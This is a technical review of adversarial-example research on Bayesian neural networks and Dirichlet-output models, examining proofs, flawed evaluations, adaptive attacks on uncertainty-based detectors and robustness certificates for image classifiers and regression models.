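In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) considered a two-class classifier whose output $p$, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if $p$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ might be 0.1. They proved that the classifier makes no confident mistakes if it meets two conditions.

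One condition is that the model classifies every training image correctly with complete certainty and is invariant to every transformation that preserves the true class. If shifting a digit never turns it into another digit, the model must give the same answer for every shifted version. Such a model correctly classifies a much larger set of images than it was trained on.

Because $p$ changes continuously, each image in the enlarged set has a small ball around it in which the model stays confident and gives the same answer. The other condition is that everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information $I$ between the label and the weights must exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, $H(\epsilon)$ is 0.325.

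The proof then takes two steps. An input inside a ball gets the same answer as the image at the center, and that answer is right. For an input outside the balls, mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so

$$H(p) \ge I > H(\epsilon)$$

and $p$ must lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, which means the model isn't confident. A detector that rejects unconfident answers would therefore accept no mistakes.

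Gal and Smith used Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres to show why invariance matters. A rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere, since every other point is a rotation of it. An idealized Bayesian model without this invariance would make no confident mistakes, but it would reject almost every point on the spheres because they were not in its training data.

The proof is short because the conditions assume so much. The uncertainty condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires the model to be unsure wherever it isn't already known to be right. No continuous model can meet this condition as literally stated. At the edge of the balls, $p$ is still within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1, so the predictive entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is at most $H(\epsilon)$, which is less than the condition requires just outside them. Lowering the required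 mutual information to $H(0.05)$, or 0.199, removes the contradiction and still guarantees that any answer with more than 95% confidence is right. But where $p$ is 0.9, over 60% of the predictive entropy would then have to come from disagreement among the sampled networks.

Gal and Smith acknowledged that they had not shown that such a model exists. Real networks are not perfectly certain about all their training data, and nobody can list every transformation that leaves the class of a photograph unchanged. Whether uncertainty rises quickly enough away from the data depends on the architecture and the prior. They considered this the main practical difficulty and blamed approximate inference for it.

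### Tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

To test the idea, they needed images whose distance from the data they could measure. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST that compressed each digit to two numbers, defined a probability density over these codes for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 random samples into training images. They then trained a small convolutional network on these images with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate inference method available. The network's mutual information was high where the density was low, as the theory requires.

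They also attacked this network and an ordinary one with the momentum iterative method and compared the damage with that from random noise of the same size.

| Network | Largest change to a pixel | Answers changed by the attack | Answers changed by noise | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
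| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger limit, the ordinary network misclassified almost every image with near-total confidence. The attack affected the HMC network little more than noise did, and that network's entropy rose. However, the attack used only one sampled network for each gradient, and Zimmermann later found that attacking a different Bayesian network this way made it look more robust than it was. The attack also wasn't designed to lower the uncertainty. Harmless noise disrupted the HMC network much more than the ordinary one, changing 23% of its answers.

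Gal and Smith used the same kind of map to compare the mutual information from dropout and from HMC on ordinary MNIST digits, at each point of a grid of codes. The map showed "holes" in dropout's uncertainty, which their other paper also describes, but none in HMC's. They used these holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. The attack queries the model across the grid, picks the points farthest from the training data where the model is still confident, and decodes them. In a small test with 15 generated images, 76% of the nonsense images received a class probability above 0.9.

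Combining several dropout networks approximates Bayesian inference better, and in these tests it made attacks less successful and easier to detect. With four networks instead of one, the momentum attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 37% to 26% at a perturbation limit of 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at 0.175. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five raised the detector's ROC-AUC from 0.63 to 0.77. However, none of the attackers in these tests took the detector into account.

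### Do the gradients cancel out?

A different argument suggested that an accurate posterior would make the classifier itself hard to attack. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied what happens with unlimited data and a very large network. In that limit, they argued, every network in the posterior fits the data manifold perfectly. The loss doesn't change along the manifold, so its gradient can only point away from it. For each such network there is another that gives the same answers on the manifold but has the opposite gradient at the image under attack. If the prior doesn't favor either one, both have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel:

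$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, \omega)\big] = 0$$

The average gradient then gives an attacker no direction to follow, even if each network is easy to fool on its own. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) later gave a fuller proof for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the data manifold is flat.

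Carbone and colleagues said that nobody can reach this limit in practice or measure how close a real network is to it. The result also concerns the gradient at a natural image, where a zero gradient doesn't rule out a wrong answer a short distance away. It is about classification and offers no support for detection. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledged that attackers had easily fooled detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty.

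The experiments seemed to confirm the theory. Carbone and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with HMC, then changed each pixel in 500 images by up to 0.1. The network classified 97.0% of the images correctly under PGD and 85.0% when the changes were random. They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished and that the network was robust. But PGD did less damage than random noise, so the attack may not have been working.

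### Errors in the earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues examined the published code for four papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks, including those by Smith and Gal, Carbone and colleagues, and Bortolussi and colleagues. They found errors in all four.

All four evaluations applied softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax to them, but a Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. The second softmax flattens those probabilities. With ten classes, it turns a probability of 1 for the right class into 0.23, and when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class, the right class gets 0.09 instead of 0. The cross-entropy then ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46 instead of from zero to infinity, so the attack gains little by pushing the model further toward a mistake.

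Smith and Gal's test on images of cats and dogs had two further problems. Batch normalization rescales a network's activations, using statistics from the current batch of images during training and fixed statistics afterward. Their code left it in training mode and ran the natural, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so a detector could be responding partly to which batch an image came from. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although the pixels ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of the picture, so the noisy images looked much alike and had very low uncertainty. Smith and Gal counted noisy images as harmless, so accepting them improved the detector's score.

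After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. They then attacked the network with dropout switched off and, starting from the resulting inputs, took 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

In Carbone and colleagues' networks, the logits were so large that the gradient was zero for many images. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, if the largest logit exceeds the others by more than about 104, the other classes' probabilities round to zero. Carbone and colleagues' attack also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, whereas Feng and colleagues recommend using the loss of the average prediction. To restore the gradients, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 during the attack, then tested the resulting images on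 the original network.

The fourth paper, by Zhang and colleagues, proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its attack used a single randomly chosen network and a step size thousands of times larger than the distortion limit. The table shows accuracy on MNIST before and after the corrections.

| Network | Attack | Original evaluation | Corrected evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
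| Carbone and colleagues, HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Carbone and colleagues, HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Carbone and colleagues, variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Carbone and colleagues, variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, limit 0.16 | PGD | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, limit 0.3 | PGD | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The corrections alone don't explain the fall from 97.0% to 2.2%, because Feng and colleagues also used a stronger attack, with 40 steps and a limit of 0.3. Carbone and colleagues had used 15 steps and a limit of 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show how the HMC network would have done under a correct attack at the original limit. But Feng and colleagues tested their own networks at smaller limits and found no marked advantage for Bayesian ones. They disputed that the theory explained the experimental results, but did not dispute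 the theory itself.

They found the softmax and gradient errors again in a method that trains Bayesian networks to be provably robust. Its reported accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 40%, and they estimated that a correct attack would reduce it to about 6%.

### Attacking accuracy, then uncertainty

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference. The last fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights, and was among the best approximations available. PGD reduced every network's accuracy to below 7%. On MNIST, the small network trained with HMC correctly classified 0.6% of the altered images, compared with 1.1% for the same network with ordinary training.

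To attack the detector as well, they designed PGD+. It runs 40 steps to make the classifier wrong, then another 40 to lower the predictive entropy, keeping the image within the same distance of the original throughout. Each step uses the average prediction of ten sampled networks. The attacker doesn't need the true labels and can use the model's prediction for the unaltered image instead. Splitting the attack largely avoids the conflict between the two goals. In their tests, PGD+ was stronger than 80 steps against accuracy alone or against a weighted sum of the two objectives.

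Feng and colleagues scored the detectors by average selective accuracy. The test set is half natural and half adversarial images. The detector rejects the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over those rejection rates. If the classifier is right on every natural image and wrong on every adversarial one, rejecting at random scores 50%. They put the best possible score at 87.5% and the worst at 12.5%.

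These two limits assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the detector rejects more images. In fact, a perfect detector that has rejected a share $r$ of the images, up to one half, leaves an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$. Averaging this over all values of $r$ gives

$$\int_0^{1/2} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\ln 2}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.847$$

so the best score is about 84.7%, and by the same reasoning the worst is about 15.3%. The difference matters for reading the results, because a score of 15% means that the detector has failed completely.

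| Inference method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | not run | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

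Apart from HMC on MNIST, every score is below 50%, so a defender would have done better to reject images at random. This is true even for ordinary PGD, which doesn't try to lower uncertainty. As with Feinman and colleagues' longer BIM attack, the model was often more certain about the altered images than about natural ones. The uncertainty steps in PGD+ helped the attacker a lot in some cases and not at all in others. With dropout on MNIST, the detector did slightly better against PGD+ than against PGD.

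By contrast, all four detectors scored between 62% and 89% against the weaker FGSM attack, so anyone who had tested only with FGSM could have concluded that Bayesian detection works.

HMC's results are the best evidence that accurate inference helps. Its score of 60.2% on MNIST is well above chance, and its score on Fashion-MNIST, though below chance, is 12 points higher than any other method's. Feng and colleagues wrote that all the methods came close to the worst possible score, but HMC didn't. Still, a score of 60.2% doesn't make a detector useful. Like the ROC-AUC, it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch while rejecting only 1% of natural images.

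It is also unclear how well these tests represent the true posterior. HMC is so slow that Feng and colleagues used it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters. They trained on 10,000 images and kept 100 samples, taking 20 very small steps between one sample and the next. Such a short chain may have explored only part of the posterior, and samples from a longer chain could disagree more. They left open how larger networks would behave under HMC.

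### Disguising unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian networks are more commonly used to recognize inputs unlike anything in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested this with an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. For a network trained on MNIST, the unfamiliar images showed clothing, and every answer about them counted as wrong. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84%, close to the maximum.

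The attacker then altered only the clothing images, using PGD to lower their predictive entropy. The score fell to 47.2% for HMC, 20.0% for dropout, 18.0% for Bayes by Backprop and 15.5% for function-space variational inference. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were photographed house numbers, the scores for all three methods tested fell to about 15.3%. The networks were more certain about nearly all of the altered house numbers than about the images they had been trained to classify.

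HMC again did best, but was still slightly worse than chance. This attack is also easier than the one on the classifier because the attacker only has to make the model confident, whatever answer it gives.

### What exact inference leaves open

Even perfect inference only computes what the prior and the data imply. Suppose a modeler's prior allows only straight lines. A few dozen accurate measurements then determine the line almost completely, so under exact inference the predictions remain nearly certain even far from any measurement.

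Neural networks allow many more functions, but the same problem can arise. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and so allow exact inference. With common architectures, the exact uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay. Results from finite networks trained with HMC were consistent with this. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) reached similar conclusions and stressed the role of the prior, which depends on both the architecture and the distribution chosen for the weights. It also found that it is hard to design a prior that gives high uncertainty on unknown kinds of input.

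This weakens Gal and Smith's explanation. They blamed approximate inference for uncertainty failing to rise away from the data, but a poor prior can cause the same failure, and more computation won't fix the prior.

Arce and colleagues attacked models for which inference really is exact. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the model's predictions for an input $x$ follow a bell curve centered on $\mu_n^\top x$. The variance of this curve has two parts:

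$$\sigma^2 + x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the posterior mean of the coefficients, $\Lambda_n$ grows with the amount of data, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Only the second part reflects the model's lack of knowledge. One of the paper's simulations had two input features, true coefficients of −1 and 2, a noise variance of 1 and 700 training points. With those values, moving an input from distance 1 to distance 2 from the origin can change the predicted mean by about 2.2, while the predictive variance rises only from about 1.001 to 1.006.

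More accurate inference can't reveal this kind of attack. The training data contains plenty of inputs like the altered one, and the model predicts them well, so its uncertainty should be low. The prediction is wrong only because the attacker has supplied false measurements.

In tests on real data, Arce and colleagues tried to move the predicted mean to twice the average outcome. On California house prices, an alteration with an L2 norm of 0.2 reduced the typical distance from this target from 2.27 to 0.36. Raising the predictive variance was harder. In the simulated data, attempts to do so worked poorly unless the training set was very small or the two features were strongly correlated.

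They also attacked a tiny neural network that predicted wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, with a posterior sampled by a variant of HMC. They imagined a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. An alteration of 0.7 raised the predicted probability that one wine scored above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9. In a related test, the winery tried to raise a wine's expected market value to 3. An attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven least informative measurements missed it by 1.36.

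One attack targeted an MNIST classifier that used variational inference. An L2 distortion of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and unfamiliar letters, although lowering the entropy of the letters was harder than raising that of the digits. The attack needed few changes to target a deep ensemble.

### Including the attacker in the model

If the trouble is that the model assumes honest inputs, one remedy is to change that assumption. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* adds a distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ for how an attacker might alter an input $x$ when the model's weights are $\theta$. The defender can use it during training, by scoring the weights on altered versions of the training inputs:

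$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)\big]$$

At prediction time, the defender can also consider which original inputs an attacker could have turned into the one received. The simplest version averages the model's predictions for all the training inputs, giving more weight to those an attacker would be more likely to turn into the received input. This requires keeping the whole training set and having a formula for the probability of each alteration. No such formula exists for most realistic attacks.

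Feng and colleagues had objected that earlier methods for training Bayesian networks on adversarial examples no longer approximated the posterior of the original model. The framework avoids this by defining a different model, which includes the alteration in the process that generates the data. Its experiments used variational inference on MNIST and on two regression tasks, wine quality and the energy efficiency of buildings. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with an L2 limit of 2.

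| Defense | Natural images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Training on natural images and fixed one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Training on natural images and attacks from a learned network | 96% | 60% |
| Inferring the original input, weights updated for each input | 89% | 81% |
| Inferring the original input, weights fixed | 87% | 77% |

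The gains are large, but conventional adversarial training usually uses stronger attacks than the one-step attack used for comparison here. The two methods that infer the original input lost some accuracy on natural images.

The experiments also tested an entropy-based detector on a mixture of digits and clothing images. The attack raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the clothing, and the detector rejected the more uncertain half. Two models, one trained on a mixture of random attacks and the other on attacks from a learned network, did best at every attack strength. This test measures resistance to false alarms and to disguised unfamiliar inputs, but no one tested whether an attack could make these models misclassify a digit confidently enough for the detector to accept it. The attack on the digits is also called PGD+, but its later steps raise entropy, while those of Feng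 and colleagues' version lower it.

Some evidence suggests that such an attack would work. Under ordinary PGD, the model trained on a mixture of attacks misclassified 30% of the digits, and its average cross-entropy was 2.88. If the correct answers contributed almost nothing to that average, the mistakes had an average cross-entropy of about 9.6, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.0001 for the right class.

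*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) also uses a posterior that accounts for the attacker, mostly for linear regression, where the loss under attack has an exact formula. This posterior was consistently more robust than the standard one, and the paper derives bounds on both posteriors' error on new data. The improvement came from changing the loss used to define the posterior, so computing the standard posterior more accurately would not have produced it.

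## Can a model be trained to be uncertain about attacks?

A more direct approach than Bayesian inference is to train the network on attacks and penalize low uncertainty on them. Even accurate Bayesian inference doesn't specify which inputs should produce high uncertainty.

In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) tried to train a model to be uncertain about attacks, using a type of network they had recently invented. They improved the training a year later. Their results are among the best reported for an uncertainty detector facing an attacker who knows about it, but the attacks they used leave some doubt about those results.

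### One network that imitates an ensemble

A Prior Network imitates an ensemble in a single run, by describing how spread out the members' predictions would be. Its output is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over vectors of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class, called a concentration parameter, and the network computes it from the logit $z_c$:

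$$\alpha_c = e^{z_c}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c, \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$$

The average prediction $\bar p$ is the ordinary softmax. The sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision, measures how tightly the vectors cluster around this average. Adding the same constant to every logit rescales the precision but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The mutual information between the label and the vector of class probabilities then has an exact formula, with no need for sampling:

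$$I = H(\bar p) - \Big[\psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \sum_c \bar p_c\, \psi(\alpha_c + 1)\Big]$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values. The table works through three cases with ten classes.

| Concentration parameters | Precision | Highest probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 for one class, 1 for each other | 110 | 0.918 | 0.463 | 0.035 |
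| 10.1 for one class, 0.1 for each other | 11 | 0.918 | 0.463 | 0.154 |
| 2 for one class, 1 for each other | 11 | 0.182 | 2.272 | 0.343 |

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, used the parameters 101 and 1 as the target for natural images, with the 101 on the right class. For adversarial images the target was 2 and 1. The right class is still the most probable, so the network learns to give the correct answer, but with about ten times the mutual information. The loss adds the two goals together:

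$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\beta_{\text{nat}})\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x')) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\beta_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

In this formula $\beta_{\text{nat}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ are the two sets of target parameters, and $\gamma$ was 30.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. Suppose people label an ambiguous image as a cat half the time and as a dog half the time. With the order reversed, as in Malinin and Gales's original method, the network is trained to cover two sharp peaks with one distribution, which it can do only by lowering that distribution's precision. The output then looks like a lack of knowledge, although the image is only ambiguous. With the order shown, the target becomes the average of the two sets of parameters, 51 for cat and 51 for dog, which is a confident prediction of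 even odds. Switching to this order cut the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 14.7% to 7.5%.

Malinin and Gales generated the training attacks using single-step FGSM with a random wrong class as the target and a random distortion. Each attack pushed the network toward the sharp Dirichlet it would normally produce for a natural image of that class, so even the training attacks were designed to cause *confident* errors.

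The two goals conflict when the alteration is tiny. If natural and altered images were equally common at some point in the space of images, the best compromise would replace the 100 that separates the right class from the others with $(100 + 30 \times 1)/31$, or about 4.2. That is close to the target for attacks, so a large $\gamma$ risks making the network uncertain about natural images as well.

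### Does the attacker face more constraints?

Malinin and Gales argued that a Prior Network is harder to evade than a detector based on confidence. To fool a confidence detector, an attacker only needs to make one logit large *relative* to the others, but mutual information also depends on the absolute size of the logits. In the table, the parameters 101 and 1 give the same class probabilities as 10.1 and 0.1, but their mutual information is more than four times lower. A mutual information detector with a threshold of 0.1 would accept the first pair and reject the second, while a confidence detector would treat them the same. Malinin and Gales concluded that an attacker has to keep both the relative and the absolute sizes of the logits the same as for the natural image.

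The detector rejects an input only when its mutual information is too high, so the attacker doesn't have to reproduce the original logits. Any logits with low enough mutual information will pass. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so high confidence in the wrong class is still enough. With ten classes, for example, an attacker who raises the probability of a wrong class to 99.7% gets a mutual information below 0.03, whatever the precision.

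If Prior Networks are harder to attack, it must be because their training discourages confident answers near altered images. Malinin and Gales (2018) make a similar point about the data manifold. An attacker has to find "holes" where the network hasn't learned to be uncertain. Training on attacks should leave fewer of these holes, but experiments are needed to determine how many remain.

### The adaptive tests

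Malinin and Gales scored attacks by their *joint success rate*, which counts an attack only if it changes the answer and also passes the detector. They set the threshold $\tau$ so that the two kinds of error are equally common:

$$\Pr\big[\text{attack changes the answer and } U(x') \le \tau\big] = \Pr\big[U(x) > \tau\big]$$

The left side is the joint success rate, and the right side is the share of natural images that the detector rejects.

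The 2018 study first tested attackers who didn't know about the detector. They ran BIM and the momentum iterative method for ten steps on CIFAR-10. The joint success rate exceeded 90% against both an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout. It reached 80% against a Prior Network trained to be uncertain only about images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. The Dirichlet output helped little without training on attacks, but adding FGSM attacks to the training reduced the peak success rate to 15%.

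They proposed that an attacker who knows about the detector could swap two probabilities. If the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a truck and an 8% chance of being a car, the attacker searches for an image with an 8% chance of being a truck and a 90% chance of being a car. The predicted class changes, but the entropy stays the same. This attack reached the target class almost every time on the ordinary network. On the Prior Networks, it reached the target class 45% of the time without FGSM training and 40% with it, even after many more steps.

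The comparison wasn't equal, though, because the attack used a different objective on the Prior Networks. It matched the swapped class probabilities when used on the ordinary network and dropout, but matched the whole Dirichlet distribution with two parameters swapped when used on the Prior Networks. In 2019 Malinin and Gales compared the two objectives on Prior Networks and found the Dirichlet one less effective. They suggested that the divergence between two sharp Dirichlets in different corners is hard to minimize because they hardly overlap. Some of the Prior Networks' apparent advantage in 2018 may have come from using the less effective attack on them.

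The 2019 test attacked every model with the momentum iterative method, using swapped class probabilities. The attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and could change each pixel by up to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the joint success rate was 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5 against an ordinary network, a network with standard adversarial training, and dropout versions of both. The Prior Network had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-100, but the attack still needed significantly more steps against it than against the other models.

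A joint success rate of 0.25 means that, at that threshold, the detector rejected a quarter of all natural images and a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Few applications could tolerate so many false alarms, and the study gives no detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

The maximum of 0.5 that Malinin and Gales describe holds only for an attack that copies the uncertainty of natural images. If natural and adversarial images have the same distribution of uncertainty scores, a threshold at the median rejects half of each. An attack that pushes uncertainty below its natural level can exceed 0.5, as the rates above 90% in the 2018 study show.

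The attack also matched class probabilities instead of targeting the detector's score, the mutual information. Class probabilities don't determine the mutual information, so an attack that exactly reproduced the probability of 0.918 could end up with a mutual information of 0.035 or 0.154, and its objective didn't favor the lower value. The Dirichlet version does control the mutual information, but it has to match one exact set of parameters, which is far more than evasion requires. Neither study tried the obvious next attack of changing the answer and then minimizing the mutual information directly. Feng and colleagues later used a very similar attack against Bayesian networks.

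### What a higher step count proves

The 2019 paper claims only that Prior Networks make attacks computationally harder, and its evidence supports this for the attack it used. The comparison with a network given standard adversarial training is particularly useful because both networks were trained on FGSM attacks, yet an attack that defeated the standard network completely was only half as successful against the Prior Network.

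A thousand steps provides little security. Carlini and Wagner had already used 200 times as many on each image when comparing losses. An attacker can do this work before submitting anything, and needs only one image that works.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on its objective, step size and momentum as well as on the defense. Sitawarin and colleagues, for example, broke a randomized defense just by improving the attack. An attack may be slow because few adversarial examples exist or because its objective has poor gradients, and we can't tell which from the number of steps. Malinin and Gales acknowledged that they had tested mainly L-infinity attacks and left an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack to future work. An L2 version of their own attack was already slightly more successful.

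In the 2018 study, attacks built on a separately trained copy of the Prior Network failed entirely, but such attacks also failed against all the other models, including the ordinary network. The failure therefore may have more to do with the attack than with Prior Networks, and it isn't strong evidence that they are protected against attackers who can't see their weights. Each adversarial example was made using a single copy, whereas the examples that Carlini and Wagner made to fool many dropout networks at once usually transferred. Training five or ten Prior Networks and attacking them together would be a better test.

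### Four Dirichlet models that had not trained on attacks

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four models with Dirichlet outputs:

- PriorNet is Malinin and Gales's Prior Network, with the improved loss.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data covers the region around an input and raises the concentration parameters where coverage is good.
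- DDNet learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble.
- EvNet learns from labels alone, by minimizing the expected squared error of the class probabilities.

They ran PGD to change the label, with no uncertainty term in the loss, and checked whether the models became less certain. Their main score was differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. The table shows how well this score separated altered CIFAR-10 images from natural ones at several limits on the L2 distortion.

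| Model | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4% | 42.1% | 32.9% | 31.2% |
| PriorNet | 53.3% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 35.4% |
| DDNet | 55.8% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| EvNet | 48.4% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 42.5% |

The percentages are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are altered, and recall is the share of altered images that the detector flags. With equal numbers of natural and altered images, guessing scores 50%. The worst possible ranking, with every altered image below every natural one, scores $1 - \ln 2$, or 30.7%. PostNet and DDNet came very close to that at the largest limit, so they were more certain about nearly all the altered images than about the natural ones. An attacker would have gained almost nothing by trying to lower the models' uncertainty.

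On images, larger alterations were harder to detect, although they should be easier. PostNet showed the opposite pattern on a table of sensor readings from electric motors, where its score fell to 36.9% at a limit of 0.5 but rose to 99.0% at a limit of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute this to its density estimate, which works better on such data than on images. Detecting large alterations helps little against an attacker who can choose smaller ones.

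They also attacked the uncertainty directly, without trying to change the label. The models had to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographed house numbers. Before the attack, PostNet, DDNet and EvNet scored between 80% and 83%, and PriorNet scored 54%. When the attacker altered the house numbers by up to 0.5 to make them look familiar, the scores fell to between 19.5% and 34.6%. Altering the CIFAR-10 images to make them look unfamiliar worked about as well. However, the models never faced an attack that had to change the label and lower the uncertainty at the same time.

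These findings don't directly refute the 2019 result, because Kopetzki and colleagues' PriorNet was trained to give uncertain predictions on CIFAR-100 images, not on attacks. Malinin and Gales had already found that such a network performs badly, with attacks reaching a joint success rate of up to 80%. The two groups agree that a Dirichlet output offers little protection by itself, but how much training on attacks adds is still an open question.

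Kopetzki and colleagues added attacked images to the training data. When the attacks had targeted the label, the models classified altered images better but became no better at detecting them. This was standard adversarial training, though. Unlike Malinin and Gales, they did not train the models to be highly uncertain about the attacked images, and they doubted that this was the right goal. A person shown a very slightly altered photograph of a frog would still call it a frog without hesitation. They argued that a model should do the same, and be uncertain only about images of unfamiliar things.

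### Guarantees that can be empty

Kopetzki and colleagues also computed certificates, which don't depend on any particular attack. They smoothed the detector's choice between "familiar" and "unfamiliar" by adding random noise to copies of each image and taking the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration below a certain L2 size can change the smoothed detector's answer. The table gives the share of images for which the answer was both correct and guaranteed. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise.

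| Model | Training | Noise level | CIFAR-10 images certified as familiar | House numbers certified as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | Ordinary | 0.1 | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| PriorNet | Ordinary | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| PostNet | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| PriorNet | Attacks on uncertainty | 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| PriorNet | Attacks on uncertainty | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| PostNet | Random noise | 0.5 | 65.3% | 73.2% |
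| EvNet | Random noise | 0.5 | 63.9% | 85.6% |

With ordinary training and a noise level of 0.5, PostNet classified every image as unfamiliar. No alteration to an image could change that result, so every house number was certified, but PostNet was also provably wrong on every CIFAR-10 image. A certificate establishes only that the detector is stable. Training on attacks against the uncertainty score often moved a model from one extreme to the other. Training on random noise gave a better balance for PostNet and EvNet, but EvNet was still provably wrong on 34% of the CIFAR-10 images.

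These certificates also concern only whether an image comes from a familiar collection. They don't show whether the classifier labels it correctly, which is what matters for an adversarial example.

### Noise instead of attacks

A network trained on particular attacks may miss others. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, tried to avoid this by training on random noise. They start from an ordinary trained network and replace its last few layers with several alternative versions, which amounts to a small ensemble sharing most of its weights. The uncertainty is the variance of the hidden features $z$ that these versions compute:

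$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|z_t - \bar z\|_2^2$$

Using features instead of class probabilities lets the method work for face recognition and object detection, where the output isn't a simple list of classes. During further training, the method changes every pixel by an independent random amount of up to $\epsilon$ and requires high variance on the result. It compares only two versions at a time, so $U$ is half the squared distance between their features.

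Random changes of up to $\epsilon$ almost never resemble an attack, although, as Deng and colleagues reason, their range covers every possible attack within that limit. If a unit adds up the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size $m$ and mixed signs, an FGSM attack changes the sum by $3072\,\epsilon m$. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect is $\epsilon m\sqrt{3072/3}$, or $32\,\epsilon m$, which is 96 times smaller. Training on noisy images therefore doesn't expose the network to what an attack does to its features. High uncertainty on these images may still carry over to adversarial ones, and Deng and colleagues report that this training considerably improves detection.

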